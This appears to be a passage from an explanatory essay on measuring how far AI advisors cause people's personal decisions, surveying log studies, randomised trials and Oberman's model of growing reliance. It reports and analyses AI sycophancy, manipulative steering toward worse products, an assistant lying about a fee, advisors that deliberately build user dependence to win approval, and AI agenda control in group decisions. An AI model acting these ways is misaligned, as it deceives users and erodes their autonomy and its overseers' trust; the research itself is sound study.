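Rosa's score can fall to 0 in the same way. If the assistant notices that she alternates between restaurants and it starts recommending whichever is next, its recommendations predict her dinners perfectly. Her own past then adds nothing to the prediction, so both Seth's measure and that of Bertschinger and colleagues give her 0. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) notes more generally that an autonomous element no longer appears autonomous once another element duplicates it.

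Rosa's score depends partly on who gets the credit for what both her past and the assistant predict. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show that this credit can go entirely to the environment (here, the assistant) or entirely to the system (Rosa). She gets 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend conditioning on the environment when the system can't influence it, and leaving the environment out when the system fully controls it. An assistant that learns from its user but also advises her falls between these cases, so neither rule determines Rosa's score.

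*Conditioning on the shared evidence* can distinguish Grace from Tom. Among claims with the same receipts, we ask whether knowing the recommendation helps predict the decision. When the assistant makes ten mistakes, the receipts alone predict all of Grace's decisions, so the recommendations add no information. For Tom, the receipts leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty per claim, and the recommendations remove all of it. The method requires a record of everything that both the person and the AI responded to. It also fails if the assistant makes no mistakes, because the receipts then predict Tom's decisions as fully as they predict Grace's.

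*Randomising the advice* works even then. A researcher could replace the recommendations on a small random sample of claims with coin tosses, and calculate the shares from that sample. Tom would follow the random recommendations, so his share would be 0, while Grace's answers would be unrelated to them, so hers would be 1. The sample has to be small because people will stop using an assistant if they notice it is talking nonsense. Albantakis similarly distinguishes measures that use observed behaviour from causal measures that require interventions. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) warns that Granger causality is not strictly a measure of causation, and that its results depend on the regression method.

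Neither repair changes Victor's share, which stays at 0.47. He departs from random advice as often as from good advice, and the receipts don't help us predict when he will.

The receipts at least let us divide the leftover uncertainty into a part that the evidence explains and a part that it doesn't. All of Grace's departures from the advice fall into the explained part, and all of Victor's into the unexplained part. With personal decisions, the unexplained part also contains the person's values. If nobody recorded that Lena wanted to keep some money back for a boiler, her departure from the assistant's £30,000 would look like the result of a die roll. A researcher could put the same choice to her again a month later, since a lasting preference should produce a similar answer and a die often won't. But a consistent answer wouldn't show that the preference reflects her values, because Frankfurt's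 unwilling addict would also give the same answer every time.

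## Chat logs and randomised trials on personal decisions

Entropy measures need a record of both the advice and the decisions. For personal decisions, the closest record is usually a chat log, which contains the advice but often not the decision. Lena's log would include the assistant's recommendation of £30,000, but not her brother's figure of £12,000 or the £26,000 she paid. Randomised trials usually record people's decisions but give only average effects.

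### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower him by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland, by pressuring him to put economic needs above nature against his real priorities, or by drafting a public comment that misstates his view.

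A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they also divide into three kinds. *Reality distortion potential* arises when a conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example because the AI agrees that the government is plotting against her. *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when she hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether she is a good person. *Action distortion potential* arises when she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, and it ranges from mild, such as asking "should I send this now?", to severe, such as letting the AI decide in many areas of her life.

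Language models rated the conversations, to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. In a validation test, Haiku kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, so the published rates may be slightly too low. Over 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation the human hadn't rated severe.

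Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two were rarer. But most people weren't discussing their personal lives. About 40 per cent of use was software development. Less than 1 per cent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent for health. The rate for all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate for decisions where autonomy matters most.

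In one group of conversations, users had the AI write their romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it supplied the exact wording and emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users appear to have sent the messages with few or no changes and come straight back for the next one. The AI's share of the wording was close to 100 per cent, but it may have played no part in the decision to pursue the other person, and the log wouldn't show whether a friend had suggested doing so.

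Some users later told the chatbot that they regretted sending what it had written, because "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues searched for remarks like this, which they counted as actual action distortion, and for signs that users had acted on false beliefs, which they counted as actual reality distortion. They found evidence of action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations (roughly 270) and of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent (roughly 720). These are minimum figures, since someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

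The researchers found no cases of actual value judgement distortion, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Someone who has fully adopted the AI's values has no reason to regret acting on them. Beth, whose dean had brainwashers instil a new set of values in her, wouldn't have complained either. The search is therefore least likely to detect the changes that historical accounts of autonomy treat as most serious.

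Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different set of conversations, on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but its cause is uncertain. Different kinds of people may have begun to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

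Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Companies that train their models on users' approval could therefore reward the behaviour that puts users at risk. But approval is hard to interpret, because a user may give it before she finds out how the advice worked, or because she likes having someone else decide. Approval may also be deserved, as Maya's approval of her pharmacist would have been.

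### Why deference is not disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues treat deference as harmless in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to submit to another person's authority. Deference disempowers them only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that don't fit their values. A doctor could greatly disempower a patient, because he controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her health. But he doesn't disempower her if he acts in what she considers her best interests.

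On this view, Maya's pharmacist did not disempower her, but the assistant disempowered Lena by lying to her about an early repayment fine, even though it had a much smaller share in causing Lena's decision than the pharmacist had in causing Maya's.

The ratings of potential are closer to a causal share than to lost autonomy, at least for value judgements and actions, because they rise with how much the user delegates to the AI. Reality distortion potential instead depends mostly on what the AI tells the user, and this was usually flattery, in which the AI agreed with something she already believed. A method that divided up the causes of such a belief might attribute it mostly to the user, since she raised the idea and kept returning to it.

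Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions they thought made disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of a crisis. Where these conditions were stronger, the potential for disempowerment was generally higher, and signs of actual disempowerment were more common among conversations with at least moderate potential. This supports recording a person's relationship with her advisor as well as the advisor's share in any one decision. But the same model rated the conditions and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so a user who wrote dramatically might have scored high on both.

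### What people ask for

Cheng and colleagues classify requests rather than conversations. In their terms, a person uses an LLM as an *oracle* when she asks it to make a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question. For each of four tasks, they pair an oracle role with one in which the LLM helps her reach her own answer.

| What the user is trying to do | Oracle role | Alternative role |
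|---|---|---|
| Understand herself or someone else | Interpreter: explains why she keeps procrastinating | Contextualiser: lists common reasons for procrastinating |
| Judge or assess something | Evaluator: rules on whether her manager was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what would make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: plans her evening | Strategist: suggests several ways to spend it |
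| Say something to someone | Ghost-writer: writes her love letter | Editor: makes her own draft warmer |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted by role about 68,000 public prompts, most of them sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. On a test sample, the model agreed with each of two human experts a little over 70 per cent of the time. The experts also often disagreed with each other, because one message can fit several roles.

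In the public data, people asked for an answer in over 90 per cent of requests to understand or judge something, but in only about 45 per cent of requests about what to do. The first figure may partly reflect how people talk, because anyone might ask a friend "Does this text mean that she is upset?" without intending to accept the friend's answer. The difference still matters for measurement. Suppose a man asks an assistant what his girlfriend's text means, reads in its reply that she is losing interest, and decides by himself to break up with her. A measure that counted only recommendations would miss this case, although the assistant supplied the belief he acted on.

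Whether people increasingly treat AI as an oracle depends on what one counts. The overall proportion of oracle requests in the older public data didn't change significantly. In the donated histories, the odds that a given person's personal request was an oracle request rose by about 40 per cent a year. If half of someone's personal requests were oracle requests one year, about 58 per cent would be the next. People also sent twice as many messages each year. Oracle requests didn't clearly rise as a proportion of all messages, including those about code and facts, partly because people less often asked the AI to write personal messages for them. The proportion rose when writing requests were excluded.

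The donors were often unaware of these habits. When an oracle role was among the three most common in a donor's history, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out of their own account 49 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the alternative roles. Some donors may have misunderstood the descriptions of the roles, but 92 per cent agreed afterwards that the analysis reflected how they used AI. After seeing it, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer answers. The donors are an unusual group, since only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study donated their histories.

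People may misjudge how often they ask an AI for answers, or how much those answers change their minds. Participants in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues made the second mistake. If someone makes both, her survey answers about an AI's influence on her will be unreliable, even if they are honest.

An advisor's behaviour can also affect how often people ask it for an answer. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from a three-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the contradicting one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one. The effect is small, but it bears on the claim that people who defer have freely chosen to do so, because an advisor can help to cause the deference.

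Researchers can use chat logs to establish what people asked, what the AI replied, and how both changed over time. To calculate the AI's share of a decision, they would also need to know what else influenced the person, what she did, and what she would have done without the AI.

### Trying to read influence from a transcript

A company could try to fill this gap by searching its logs with *manipulation detectors*, programs that look for tactics such as flattery or making someone feel guilty. In *Measuring Models’ Manipulation*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University tested such detectors by comparing their output with measured changes in people's beliefs.

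In a study by Shen and colleagues, more than 1,000 people each picked a personal problem, such as loneliness. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support. They then exchanged five to ten turns with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the model to serve the user's interests, some other interest, or no interest in particular.

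When the model served other interests, the median change was 3.3 points but the standard deviation was about 22, so most people hardly moved and some moved a great deal. The detectors' scores were almost unrelated to how far people moved. The highest correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

This may be because people notice crude tactics and reject them, and because a gentle remark that draws on what the AI knows about them may influence them without looking manipulative. Colin's assistant only mentioned his mother, who really had been a nurse. A detector would need information about the company's commission to find anything wrong with that.

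Some of the change must be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. But noise doesn't explain the detectors' failure, because general-purpose language models predicted the same changes better, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.44. These models were also given the person's prior beliefs, which may explain part of their advantage. Even the best model left about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Ratings of disempowerment potential are based on the user's behaviour as well as the AI's, so they might predict changes better than the detectors, but testing this would require comparing the ratings with measured changes.

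### What people do after the conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a trial that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran with about 2,300 people in the UK. One group spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75 per cent of them later said they had followed its advice. A few weeks after the conversation, this group's well-being was no better than that of a comparison group who had only chatted casually with the AI.

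The comparison group lets us estimate the effect on well-being, but not how many people would have done the same thing without the advice. The 75 per cent is therefore closer to how often Priya agreed with her AI than to how often it changed her decisions. The figure is also self-reported.

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides a better record of what people did, because it links the questions American investors asked an AI assistant, and its answers, to their trades. After investors began using the assistant, they shifted their money toward index funds and away from individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected annual return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios.

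This solves the problem of the missing decision, but the investors chose when to start using the assistant. Baldinger compared how their portfolios changed with how other portfolios changed over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a fall in the market. But the comparison can't rule out that someone had just decided to diversify, opened the assistant for that reason, and then bought an index fund she would have bought anyway.

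In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning about 4,000 Americans to four groups in July 2026. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, one talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, one did both and one did neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back.

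The conversation changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Suppose people who expect higher prices normally spend an extra $20 a month to buy things before prices rise, but spend $10 less if they have also talked to the AI. Their belief would be the same in both cases, but the AI would have changed how they acted on it. We couldn't say how much of the $10 cut came from the belief and how much from the advice, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its width.

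The AI left people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their grasp of economic ideas largely unchanged, so it seems to have influenced them mainly by recommending what to do, and hardly at all by teaching them about the economy. Gorodnichenko and Heil think many households don't know how to act on their beliefs, so advice fills a gap. But people changed their spending without coming to understand inflation much better. On Hills's view of deference, this would be more troubling if the question had been a moral one.

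### Advice that people like and advice that changes what they do

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, people discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, or received no advice. About 570 people took part, including the human advisors.

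| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Words from the advisor | 525 | 65 | – |
| Advisors who endorsed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Advisors who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The trial was too small to show that the advice had no effect. Talking to the AI could still have lowered the average donation by as much as £10.

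The AI's tendency to go along with people probably explains much of the result. When Maier and colleagues put the choice directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested donating about as much as the human advisors did, so the users had evidently influenced its advice before it could influence them. Most of what the AI wrote supported a plan that the person already had, though someone judging from the transcripts might think it had dominated the discussion, because it produced eight times as many words as a human advisor.

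An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, and a few participants did change their donations substantially after talking to the AI. One cut hers by £96 and another by £73. In general, though, the amounts people named before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave.

An experiment that ProMarket describes produced the opposite pattern. Shoppers who used a conversational AI trusted it less than other shoppers trusted ordinary search, and found the task harder, but they spent more. With a customised AI, they spent over a euro more on average from a small budget, and the products they chose had no better ratings. The proposed explanation is that the AI changed which products people saw. It could do this even if they didn't trust it, just as an assistant that never mentions pensions can influence Lena's decision without persuading her of anything.

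So whether people like an AI's advice may not show whether it changes what they do. The direction of the advice seems to matter more. The chatbot in the donation trial had no goal of its own and mostly backed each person's plan, so its influence had no common direction. In the inflation trial, the AI told most people to cut back, and the group spent less as a result.

The effect can be much larger when someone gives the AI a goal. In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people chose between two funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the proportion who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. For about half of the participants, the fund they chose therefore depended on which chatbot they used. The share was more than half if the chatbots put some people off the funds they promoted.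 The chatbots were no less effective when people knew that they came from a bank with an interest in the choice.

These results are consistent with the AI having considerable power over people that it doesn't normally use. A company that measured its chatbot's influence while the chatbot was only agreeing with users would get a low figure, but that figure could rise sharply if the company changed the chatbot's hidden instructions. Pettit would say that the users were in the company's power even before the change.

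### From an average to one person's decision

Even a large trial with a clear result doesn't show which decisions the AI changed. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave some households access to a chatbot that could help them appeal against their property tax. Among households with access, 50.5 per cent filed an appeal without a human agent, compared with 41.4 per cent of those without. Only 78 per cent of those with access started a conversation. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the chatbot raised the rate among its users by about 12 percentage points.

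Suppose 1,000 households have access to the chatbot. About 505 of them appeal without an agent, and about 414 would have done so without the chatbot. If the chatbot never discourages anyone, it caused 91 of the 505 appeals, or 18 per cent. But nothing distinguishes those 91 households from the other 414, since all 505 had access to the chatbot and appealed.

If the chatbot talked some households out of appealing, it must have talked more than 91 others into it. At the extreme, it could have discouraged all 414 that would otherwise have appealed and persuaded 505 of the remaining 586. This is implausible, but the two percentages don't rule it out. They show only that between 18 and 100 per cent of the households that appealed wouldn't have done so without the chatbot.

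That probability isn't a causal share either, since the household also wouldn't have appealed without its tax bill. The baseline matters here too, because some of the extra households might have hired an agent if they hadn't had the chatbot. For those households, the chatbot would have replaced another advisor without causing an additional appeal.

Logs can help to narrow this down. The trial by Holz and colleagues shows that the chatbot made a difference on average, and their transcripts and click records suggest that it helped households to evaluate the available information and act on it. A household that asked how to interpret comparable house prices and then appealed probably resembles Nadia, who checked her assistant's claims against the official pay scales. A household that asked only whether to appeal, and did as it was told, would have contributed less of its own judgement.

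Researchers can better estimate an AI's effect on one person by randomising across that person's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant completed ten tasks, some with no AI, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a more sycophantic one. Three or four tasks of each type allow only a rough comparison within one person. If someone's decisions vary by £20 from task to task for unrelated reasons, the difference between two averages of three tasks has a standard error of about £16. The chatbot would have to change that person's decisions by more than £30 on average for the effect to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

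More tasks would make the estimate more precise, and would suit repeated choices such as how much to save each month. They wouldn't help with a decision that someone makes once, such as whether to marry. For that, a researcher could combine the average effect from a trial with the log of the person's conversation and ask what else the person had considered, but the estimate would still depend on a model of how those causes worked together.

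## A model in which the advisor's influence grows with use

Most of these trials lasted minutes or weeks, and each measures the AI's average influence over that time. If people rely on an advisor more the longer they use it, a figure from the first week could be much too low by the second year. Adam Oberman models this possibility in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The AI in the model can only send messages, but its messages change how often the person does what it recommends.

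Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. Her goals are the same as before, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

### Two equations

The *influence coefficient*, written ε, is the fraction of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advisor's messages. The model runs in rounds, and in each round the person's next situation comes from a mixture:

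xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ, mₜ)

Here xₜ is the driver's situation in round t and mₜ is the assistant's message. T₀ gives the probability of each next situation if she acts on her own, and D gives it if she follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, she takes the recommended turn one time in five and follows her own route otherwise. A weight of advice of 0.2 would instead mean moving her judgment a fifth of the way toward the advice.

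The second equation describes how reliance changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

Reliance, ε, fades at a rate δ, and each message builds it at a rate η. Suppose ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1. Fading reduces ε to 0.19, and the message adds 0.08, a tenth of the gap between 0.2 and 1, giving 0.27. If every message has the same effect, ε levels off at η / (η + δ), which is two-thirds here.

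Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. A message can also build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. If the assistant praises the route the driver had already chosen, a counterfactual test would show no effect on her route, but she becomes more likely to follow the next message.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. We choose the best plan for the rounds in which she acts on her own and then assume the advisor sends the messages that are worst for her. The full measure repeats this for every goal she might have. Like Pettit's account of domination, which Oberman cites, the measure counts power that the advisor never uses.

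In the simplest case, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy task worth 0. Without the advisor, she would always do the hard task. If the advisor always recommends the easy task, she does the hard one in a fraction 1 − ε of rounds, so she can guarantee herself an average of 1 − ε per round.

Giving the advisor more influence never increases what she can guarantee. An advisor with an influence of 0.4 can do at least as much harm as one with 0.2, because it can imitate the weaker advisor by telling her, half the time, to do what she was going to do anyway.

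This argument requires what Oberman calls the Echo assumption, that for anything the person might do, the advisor can send messages that recommend it and lead to the same result. The assumption is realistic for a chatbot, which can write almost anything, but it would fail for a device that can only say "turn left". If that device earns approval when the driver turns right, it becomes less successful as the driver becomes more obedient.

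The argument also assumes that when the person doesn't obey, the advice has no effect on her choice. Oberman shows that this assumption understates her guaranteed power if she uses the advice to form her own plan. For example, the driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. When the advisor's influence is complete, such inferences no longer help her because she never acts on her own plan. Whether her guaranteed power falls steadily between the two extremes is an open question.

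### When building reliance pays

In the model, the advisor also has a reason to build reliance. In each round, the AI earns approval from the user and can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Oberman assumes that people who defer to an advisor question its answers less and rate them more highly. In the numerical example, full reliance adds 1 point of approval per round. A reliance-building answer lowers approval by 0.1 points and turns 1 per cent of the person's remaining independence into reliance. Approval in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as approval now, and reliance doesn't fade.

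The first reliance-building message raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval to every later round. After discounting, that is worth:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.19

This is more than the 0.1 in approval that the advisor loses by sending the message, so sending it raises total approval. Later messages gain less because the person has less independence left to lose. Each is worth 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to 0.1 when ε reaches about 0.47. The advisor earns the most approval by sending 64 reliance-building messages in a row and giving the most helpful answers from then on. By that point, the person can guarantee herself only about 0.53 per round.

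Now suppose the relationship consists of separate sessions, and ε returns to 0 after each one. In a 15-round session, the first message earns 0.097 over the 14 rounds that follow it, so it isn't worth sending. In a 16-round session, it earns 0.102 and is worth sending. The same calculation for longer sessions gives the following results.

| Length of session | Reliance-building messages in the best policy | Influence they produce |
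|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds | 27 | 24% |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 42% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The incentive begins when the number of rounds rises from 15 to 16, but the person loses very little at that point. Most of the loss comes in much longer relationships.

The numbers are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to small changes in them. If reliance faded by 5 per cent a round, the first message would earn only 0.097 even in an endless relationship, and the advisor would never have a reason to send it. If approval in the next round counted for 99 per cent as much as approval now, and reliance didn't fade, the advisor would gain from building reliance as long as ε was below 0.90.

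The assumption that reliance raises approval is plausible but needs testing. Claude users approved of potentially disempowering conversations, which fits this assumption, but they may have just liked that Claude agreed with them.

### Checking influence once

Suppose a regulator tests an assistant on the day of its release, finds that new users rarely follow it, and certifies it as safe. In the model, the advisor can then raise ε from any starting point to 0.47 or more, depending on how much future approval counts. Oberman proves that the starting level alone doesn't guarantee any limit on the eventual loss, short of losing everything. The certificate therefore can't rule out a bad outcome, though some deployments may still end well.

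Checking whether each message shifts behaviour by more than the current ε doesn't help either. People obey the advisor only a fraction ε of the time, so every message passes, and the permitted shift grows as ε rises.

The same problem affects any causal share measured at launch. A share of 5 per cent among people in their first week does not show what the share will be later. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly and report how long each had used the assistant. They could occasionally randomise the advice, as with the expense claims, and see whether people follow the random recommendations more often as the months pass. They would also need to test the assistant with the memory settings and session lengths that the public gets, since in the model these can determine whether building reliance is worthwhile.

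### Caps and resets

Oberman compares two safeguards that could work better than a single check. A *cap* keeps ε below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations. For example, an employer might have staff decide half their cases without the assistant. A *reset* returns ε to a low level after a set number of rounds.

A cap limits how much guaranteed power a person can lose, but the limit may be high. In Oberman's general result, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the cap and γ is the discount of 0.95. With a cap of 5 per cent, this bound is 20, which is also the most she could have gained in total, so the result guarantees her nothing unless the cap is below 5 per cent. The bound is this large because one bad step can affect every later round.

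Suppose an assistant keeps advising a man to sell his house at a loss, and he couldn't buy it back. If he has a 5 per cent chance of following each recommendation, he has about an 8 per cent chance of still owning the house after 50 of them. Neither a cap nor a reset can undo the sale. A cap also leaves the advisor with a reason to build reliance up to the permitted level.

Short sessions with resets remove that reason, but only for an advisor that seeks approval. An advisor with another goal could still build reliance as fast as possible. At the growth rate in the example, it could reach an influence of 13 per cent within a 15-round session, and at ten times that rate it could reach 77 per cent. Someone who trusts the assistant from the start of a session would be even more exposed. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap limits good advice too, and a reset erases the memory that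 can make an assistant useful.

Resets also have a practical weakness. In the model, a reset restores the person's independence, but a company can wipe only the chatbot's memory, and the user still remembers that last week's advice was helpful. In *Tailored to you*, a trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For some of them, the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. People in every group became slightly more willing to accept and act on its advice over the five days, and this willingness grew no faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

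### Whether reliance really grows

A longer trial gives less support to steady growth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks and wiped the chat history each time. People with a flattering or neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their intention to act on its advice didn't grow. That intention was consistently stronger with the flattering one. So flattery seems to have raised reliance without making it grow over time, whereas in Oberman's model repeated flattery would keep raising it.

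Reliance may also start high and then fall. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Reliance tended to be high early on and fell only when people learned that the model had misled them.

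When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the model's record made no reliable difference. Oberman also assumes that the quality of the advice has no effect on how reliance grows. This assumption looks wrong where people soon learn the right answer, but reasonable for decisions such as whether to leave a husband, where they may never learn it.

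Cheng and colleagues collected the longest record, a set of donated chat histories that runs from December 2022 to August 2026. Over that period, the donors asked for answers more often and also changed what they asked for. Among a donor's subjective personal requests, the odds of asking the AI to make or approve a decision rose by 24 per cent a year, and the odds of asking it to explain a situation or someone's behaviour rose by 76 per cent a year. The odds of asking only for a set of options fell by 19 per cent a year. The assistants improved greatly over those years, so these changes may be a response to better advice rather than an effect of use itself.

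Talking to an AI may make people more likely to talk to one again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), though, people made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. But programmers who found it unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

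The evidence that people are consulting AI more often is stronger than the evidence that they are following more of its advice. More frequent consultation alone would raise ε, even if people still followed the same proportion of the answers.

### What one coefficient leaves out

The model assumes that, at a given ε, a person is as likely to follow a terrible recommendation as a sensible one. Maya almost always follows her pharmacist, but she would refuse to swallow forty tablets at once, so she can guarantee herself much more than the model implies. The same is true of Irene, who rejects the recommendations that her receipts contradict. To estimate what an advisor could make people do, researchers would need to know how obedience changes as the advice gets worse.

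Oberman also accepts that a single number oversimplifies reliance, which varies by subject and by habit. An ε of 0.5 could describe someone who follows half of all advice, or someone who always follows navigation directions and never follows advice about her marriage. A cap on average reliance would let the second person become completely dependent on the assistant for directions.

The model leaves out changes in what a person wants and losses of skill, although the driver who can no longer find her own way has clearly lost a skill. Suppose she used to choose a good route nine times out of ten and now does so only six times. The model still compares her with the driver she used to be, and a reset would return the decisions to someone who has become worse at making them. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this loss as a trade-off between a worker's immediate productivity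 with AI and the erosion of her skill. In that model, skill can erode even if no one tries to make the worker dependent.

Field studies of reliance often measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately, but not whether they could still do the reasoning without it. For example, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time while recognising its imperfections.

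High influence can also be good for people. If the advisor in the simplest case always recommends the hard task, the person does it every time, just as she would alone. Her guaranteed result is only 1 − ε, because she would follow the advisor if it changed its recommendation. Oberman's overall index of loss takes the actual advice into account, so it is zero here, and it can be negative if an advisor helps someone do better than she would alone. A report on an assistant should therefore give the guaranteed result alongside the index, because the index measures how she is doing under the current advice but not how exposed she is to a change in it.

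### When people keep every vote

Oberman's model concerns one person and one advisor. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead model group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They track the distribution, minimum size and membership of *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose members can settle a question if they agree.

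Suppose three school governors choose a head teacher by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so there are three smallest coalitions, all human. If an AI system replaces one governor, only one of those coalitions is still entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single smallest coalition decides everything. If that coalition contained only AI systems, people would have no say.

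Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose control of a decision. They can lose their places in the group, they can have to share the decision with AI systems, or an AI can shape the options that reach them, which is called *agenda control*. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options that the AI has excluded.

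An AI could even control the result without excluding anything. Suppose the three governors rank the candidates as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First governor | Adams | Brown | Clark |
| Second governor | Brown | Clark | Adams |
| Third governor | Clark | Adams | Brown |

Two of the three governors prefer Adams to Brown, two prefer Brown to Clark, and two prefer Clark to Adams. If they vote on two candidates and then put the winner against the third, the candidate who enters last always wins. An assistant that draws up the order of voting can therefore choose the head teacher. All three governors still vote as they like, and none has followed a recommendation about whom to support.

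Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. The school would meet such a minimum even if it required every voter to be human, so policymakers would also need a rule on who sets the options and the order of voting.

Agenda control is equally hard to detect in a personal decision. Lena is the only voter on her mortgage, so a count of coalitions would show her in complete control even if the assistant never mentioned her pension. Oberman links agenda control to the decline in what a person can guarantee, but his model keeps the list of available actions fixed, so paying into the pension would still count as something Lena could do even if it never occurred to her.

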